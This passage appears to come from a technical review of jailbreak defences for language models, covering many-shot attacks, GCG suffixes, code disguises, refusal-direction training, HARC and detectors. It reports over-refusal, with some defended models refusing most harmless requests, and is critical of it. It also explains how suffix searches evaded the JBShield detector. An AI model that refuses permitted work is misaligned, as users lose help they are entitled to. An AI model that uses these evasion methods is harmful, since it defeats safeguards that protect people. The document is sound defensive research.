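MMLU scores hardly changed, but over-refusal rose sharply, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to minimize it. Over-refusal was worse with one version of ordinary fine-tuning, which eliminated the attack on Qwen but made the model refuse 98.5% of the harmless requests.

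On Llama, the defence also lowered GCG's success rate from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which restates requests in formal logic, from 30% to about 15%. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that their method generalizes. But a GCG suffix doesn't need the past tense, so the heads that detect tense are unlikely to explain GCG's drop. The fine-tuning probably made the model more cautious in general. The over-refusal figures reported with these two attacks differ from those in the main results, so they may not all come from the same trained model.

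Defences built around particular attention heads may work poorly against other attacks, because attacks can weaken refusal through different mechanisms. A defence that targets an early step, such as detecting tense, protects only against attacks that use that step.

### Many-shot attacks and ordinary learning from examples

A defence against many-shot jailbreaking has to stop the model from learning from one kind of example while letting it learn from others. Working with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the model's real role markers from the user's text, so an attacker has to make up labels for the fake conversation. They also fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that end with the assistant behaving properly.

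With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model responded appropriately to about 55% of one set of harmful questions, but to only 3–4% of prompts that encouraged it to insult the user. Removing the markers raised these figures to 99% and 27–46%. Fine-tuning alone raised both to at least 97%. The researchers suspect that removing the markers worked partly because an 8B model handles unfamiliar labels poorly, so larger models may benefit less.

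Anil and colleagues found earlier that fine-tuning changed only the constant $C$ in the attack's power law, so an attacker could compensate by adding examples. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve itself, and think that training on made-up labels caused this. They could test this only within a window of about 8,000 tokens.

In a test of ordinary learning from examples, the model did as well after the fine-tuning as before. It had to work out from up to 64 examples, without instructions, how to label a row of ones and zeros as odd or even. The training data included number-sequence tasks meant to protect this ability, so performance on other few-shot tasks could still have fallen. In long ordinary conversations, language-model judges chose the original model's answers more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's.

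Chen and colleagues propose a simpler fix that adds one fixed example of a harmful question and a refusal after the user's question. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of many-shot attacks fell from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study reports the 63.5% figure for 32 examples in one place and 64 in another, so the exact strength of the attack is unclear. The added refusal example also stopped two attacks that build up over several turns.

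Chen and colleagues think that the refusal reverses the harmful examples' effect on the model's state at the question. It can't literally do this, because it comes after the question and can only affect later computation. Its position matters a lot, since attacks on Llama still succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal example came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when it came in the middle. The model may just be following the most recent example, in which case the defence relies on the same tendency as the attack.

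Scores on general and long-context tests fell by at most 0.7 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The study did not separately test learning from examples. Such a test would be useful because the added refusal comes between a user's examples and the answer.

### Why induction heads have to stay

If suffixes work by copying, disabling induction heads might block them, but it would also impair the copying a model needs to quote a document, repeat an unusual name or keep variable names consistent in a program. When Feucht and colleagues removed such heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it. A coding assistant that did this would be very unreliable.

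The model would lose much of its ability to copy exactly. Few-shot learning would probably suffer less, because in models above a billion parameters it depends more on function-vector heads. Many-shot attacks might survive for the same reason. The benefit against optimized suffixes is unknown.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried a gentler intervention, adding vectors to the model's internal state to make it clearer which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Every version either failed to weaken the many-shot attack or also disrupted normal use of the context. A more selective defence might block induction heads from reading the suffix while letting them read the rest of the prompt, but it would have to identify which tokens belong to the suffix.

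## Defences that make refusal harder to suppress

If most successful attacks end by weakening the refusal signal, a developer could defend against them without knowing how each one weakens it. The model would have to learn to keep refusing even when the signal is weak.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested six kinds of attack, including GCG, persuasion and handwritten templates. All six reduced the signal along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. On a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training, one of the six, FlipAttack, which disguises a request by scrambling it, removed 96.4% of the refusal signal and succeeded 82% of the time. When the researchers restored the signal during the answer, success fell to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. This suggests that a more robust refusal signal would have stopped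 FlipAttack. It doesn't show why the attack worked, because strengthening the refusal direction can make a model refuse anything.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse with part of the refusal direction missing, a method they call DeepRefusal. They compute the direction once, before training begins. During fine-tuning, they remove it from the internal state $h$ at random layers $\ell$ and token positions $t$:

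$$h_t^{(\ell)\prime} = h_t^{(\ell)} - Q_\ell\, M_{\ell,t}\,\big(\hat r \cdot h_t^{(\ell)}\big)\,\hat r.$$

$Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The removal happens only when both are 1, so with $p = 0.5$ it affects about a quarter of the combinations of layer and position. The correct answer to a harmful request is still a refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse using other signals.

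The training also prepares the model for prefilling by including some answers that begin with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and then switch to a refusal.

The table shows attack success rates before and after DeepRefusal. The handwritten templates come from a public collection that includes many role-plays.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Handwritten templates | Code disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24% → 2% | 7.0% → 0% | 87.1% → 0.2% |
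| Llama-2-7B | 34% → 6% | 7.6% → 0% | 49.0% → 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 46% → 0% | 10.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% → 8% | 82.8% → 1.5% | 86.5% → 73.5% |

Three of the models already resisted most of the templates, so Mistral's result is the best evidence that the method works against role-play. Mistral is also the only model on which the method failed to stop the code disguise. Before the training, Mistral gave harmful answers to 36.7% of plain harmful requests, so it may have had a weaker ability to recognize harm for the training to build on, but Xie and colleagues don't test this.

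They did test the two parts of the training separately on Llama-3-8B, using the same data.

| Training | GCG | Handwritten templates | Code disguise | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals only | 62% | 3.0% | 58.8% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 50% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 3.0% |
| With direction removal | 50% | 0% | 5.2% | 83.7% |
| With both | 2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Removing the direction was enough to stop the readable attacks, but GCG still succeeded half the time unless the training included both parts. This is likely because a suffix can both produce a compliant opening and weaken refusal, so if the training protects against only one, the search can still exploit the other. This fits the earlier evidence from Gemma 2 that suffixes keep affecting the model after the opening is in place. However, these results come from one model, and GCG's success rate varied by several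 points between repeated runs.

Ordinary refusal training alone made Llama-3-8B more vulnerable to GCG, raising the attack's success rate from 24% to 62%. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training had the same effect on Qwen3-4B.

After DeepRefusal training, removing the original refusal direction from Llama-2-7B no longer produced any harmful answers. But when the researchers calculated a new direction from the trained model and removed that one, 36.9% of the answers were harmful. The training had apparently moved much of the model's refusal to a new direction, which an attack could then target.

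### Training several refusal directions in turn

Coalson and Hong try to make refusal harder to suppress by training the model to learn several ways to refuse. They borrow the engineering terms "fail-open", for a lock that opens when the power fails, and "fail-closed", for one that stays shut. They consider current models fail-open because suppressing one refusal direction is often enough to stop refusal, even if the model has others.

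The training runs for ten rounds. Each round starts by using gradient descent to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests while that direction and those from all earlier rounds are removed. On harmless requests, nothing is removed, and the model learns to stay close to its original predictions.

The directions need not be perpendicular, so removing them one after another could bring part of an earlier one back. For example, take the state $(3, 4, 2)$ and the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Removing the first gives $(0, 4, 2)$, and then removing the second gives $(-1.92, 1.44, 2)$, which again has a component along the first. Coalson and Hong therefore remove everything in the space that the directions span:

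$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. In the example, this leaves $(0, 0, 2)$.

They generated new GCG and PAIR attacks against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing old ones.

| Model | GCG | PAIR (rewriting) | FlipAttack (disguise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0% → 1.5% | 11.0% → 4.0% | 10.0% → 0% |
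| Llama-3-8B | 17.5% → 1.0% | 18.5% → 1.5% | 23.0% → 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.5% → 3.0% | 31.0% → 2.0% | 21.0% → 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0% → 1.0% | 32.0% → 3.0% | 82.0% → 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.0% → 2.0% | 27.0% → 1.0% | 61.0% → 3.0% |

Across all six attacks and five models, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal. The difference was largest for PAIR on Gemma-2-9B, where DeepRefusal reduced the success rate only from 32% to 26%.

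To see whether attacks still suppress refusal, the researchers measured the learned directions in Llama-3-8B. Only the first five were noticeably active on harmful requests. GCG weakened all five by 10–15%, while PAIR and AutoDAN weakened the first two by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. Enough of the signal apparently remained for the model to refuse, since GCG succeeded on only 1.0% of requests and PAIR on 1.5%. AutoDAN's result adds little because the attack had never succeeded on this model, even before the training.

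These measurements fit the fail-closed idea but don't prove that the extra directions stopped the attacks. Almost all of the attacks failed, so the percentages mostly describe failures. Comparing the failures with the few successes would be more informative.

In another test, removing all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The rate rose to 97% when the training had removed only the newest direction in each round, so removing the directions jointly during training makes a large difference. The 1% result also shows that the model can refuse without any of the ten directions. Coalson and Hong suggest that the last rounds may have taught it a nonlinear way of refusing that no single direction captures.

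Another defence, latent adversarial training, trains the model to resist harmful disturbances to its internal state. The average attack success rate against it was 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for the defence that teaches the model separate refusal directions. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so multiple refusal directions may not be essential for this level of protection.

Prefilling still worked on 83.5–87.5% of requests to the trained Llama-3-8B, the model with the lowest success rates for attacks in the prompt. The model's new ways of refusing seem to act mostly before the answer begins. An attack that tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request still succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 12% to Gemma-2-2B, down from 98% and 82%.

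### Linking recognition of harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues found that persona attacks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. In response, their method, HARC, trains the two signals to rise together. If recognizing harm reliably triggered refusal, an attack would have to suppress both signals.

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the model's state at the end of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the refusal direction and the state at the end of the template. For a harmful request, the training reduces

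$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m = 0.5$. If a request has a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the loss is $0 + 0.4$, so the training raises only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar loss penalizes either signal for being positive. HARC also applies both losses to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model recognizes harm only once it has started writing.

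The formula raises each signal separately and has no term that makes one depend on the other, so any link between them has to develop indirectly. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the layers HARC targeted, which suggests that a link developed.

The scores below are average harm ratings from a judge, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, though Chua and colleagues call them attack success rates. A score of 0.35 could mean that 35% of answers were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every answer was mildly harmful.

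| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 0.47 → 0.06 | 0.75 → 0.14 |
| Persuasion | 0.66 → 0.01 | 0.73 → 0.04 |
| Nested fiction | 0.25 → 0.01 | 0.64 → 0.01 |
| Code disguise | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

HARC nearly eliminated the persuasion and fiction attacks but had little effect on the code disguise. We would expect this if the defence relies on the model detecting harm, because the disguise produces almost no harmfulness signal in the prompt. HARC worked better on the 70B version of Llama, where the score for code fell from 0.69 to 0.24.

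Chua and colleagues partly blame the loss, which they say has almost no gradient when a state is perpendicular to both directions. That explanation seems wrong. If $\theta$ is the angle between a state $h$ and a direction, the gradient of their cosine similarity has length

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

which is largest when they are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training set contained none of the test's code disguises, so the model never learned to recognize harm in them.

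A signal during the answer could still help against disguised requests. On Llama, a version of HARC trained only on answer positions had a lower, and so better, score for code (0.22) than the full method. But a version trained only on prompt positions also scored slightly better than the full method (0.27), so the difference may be noise.

HARC should work against GCG suffixes if the suffixes leave the harmfulness signal intact, but Chua and colleagues didn't test GCG or any attack designed to defeat HARC. They found that someone with access to the weights could undo the defence by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples.

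### A detector that failed and its replacement

Developers can also use a model's internal signals to detect attacks. JBShield, an earlier detector, measures how strongly the model represents a prompt as harmful and how much the prompt resembles a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high. The JBShield paper reports that no adapted GCG attack got past the detector in some settings.

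*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested JBShield on Llama-3-8B with new suffix searches. When a search only weakened refusal, the harm score stayed high for 93% of the suffixes, and few suffixes both fooled the detector and produced a harmful answer. This is further evidence that a suffix can suppress refusal while the model still registers harm.

However, when the search also penalized the harm score, it got past the detector. In the attack's best setting, 88 of 100 searches produced a suffix, and 53.4% of those suffixes drew a harmful answer that JBShield missed, which is about 47 of the original 100 requests. The jailbreak score was high every time, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high.

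If a search can lower the harm reading along with refusal, as these suffixes suggest, an attacker who knows about HARC may be able to weaken the signal it depends on. JBShield measures harm differently, so the result may not carry over directly.

Derya and Sunar built a replacement that looks for unusual patterns. It measures the state's similarity to the refusal direction in three layers and at the last five tokens, which gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers. It then compares the list with those of ordinary harmless requests and plain harmful ones. For each group, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance is

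$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}.$$

The detector flags a prompt that is far from both the harmless and the harmful group. For example, if each of the 15 numbers averaged 0.1 for harmless requests and 0.5 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a prompt that scored 0.3 on every number would be two standard deviations from both averages on each. If the numbers also varied independently, its distance from each group would be $2\sqrt{15}$, or about 7.7. In the study, suffixes optimized against JBShield had a median distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for ordinary prompts.

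The new detector caught all 164 of these suffixes at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. It caught 88% of standard GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. The best attack the researchers designed against the detector itself succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps.

They attribute the low success rate to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking like a harmless request. But harmless requests also have a weak refusal signal, so the two goals don't have to conflict. It may instead be hard to find tokens that achieve both at once. The low detection rate for PAIR suggests that fluent text can achieve both more easily. All of these tests used one model.

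### The cost in refused harmless requests

Any method that strengthens refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and fixed steering edits seem especially prone to this. Chowdhury and colleagues edited models' states to reverse the effect of a role-play scenario, adding the same vector for every prompt, harmful or not. Refusal of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B.

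Training on both harmful and harmless examples can make refusal more selective. Coalson and Hong measured refusals on 50 harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | No added defence | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 30% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 66% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 38% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 28% | 4% |
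| Granite-4.1-8B | 6% | 62% | 0% |

Fail-closed training was more selective on every model except Llama-2-7B. Training on 200 other requests from the same test may have helped, though DeepRefusal also trains on requests of this kind. On Granite, a more recent model, GCG succeeded 4% of the time against DeepRefusal and 10% of the time against fail-closed training.

DeepRefusal's removal probability $p$ directly affects the balance between safety and over-refusal. The table shows how Llama-3-8B responded.

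| $p$ | GCG success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 49.5% |

Raising $p$ above 0.5 added almost no protection and made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues say their method doesn't significantly increase over-refusal, but they give no figure for the original model on this test.

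HARC had the fewest side effects on small models. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-72B, however, these refusals rose from 0.4% to 3.5%, and refusals of a second set of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary prompts, the replacement detector would raise 50,000 false alarms per million such prompts. At a stricter threshold that flags 1%, it detected 81% of the suffixes optimized against JBShield, down from 100%.

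### How much the explanation still matters

A developer can use these defences without knowing whether a suffix works by copying or persuasion. DeepRefusal and fail-closed training both greatly reduced the success of GCG suffixes and of most readable attacks, without any attack strings in their training data. The tests were mostly on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the results are less certain for the largest models.

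The choice of defence depends largely on whether an attack hides the harm from the model or only stops the model from acting on it. HARC did poorly against the code disguise, which hides the harm, and so did DeepRefusal on Mistral. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states behind harmful answers, cut the disguise's success rate on Mistral from 86.5% to 15.4%. A defence that acts on harmful output may therefore be a useful backup when the model doesn't recognize the request as harmful.

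The persuasion explanation is still relevant here because it includes the possibility that an optimized suffix makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. The attack on JBShield suggests that this can happen, and training refusal alone might not stop such a suffix.
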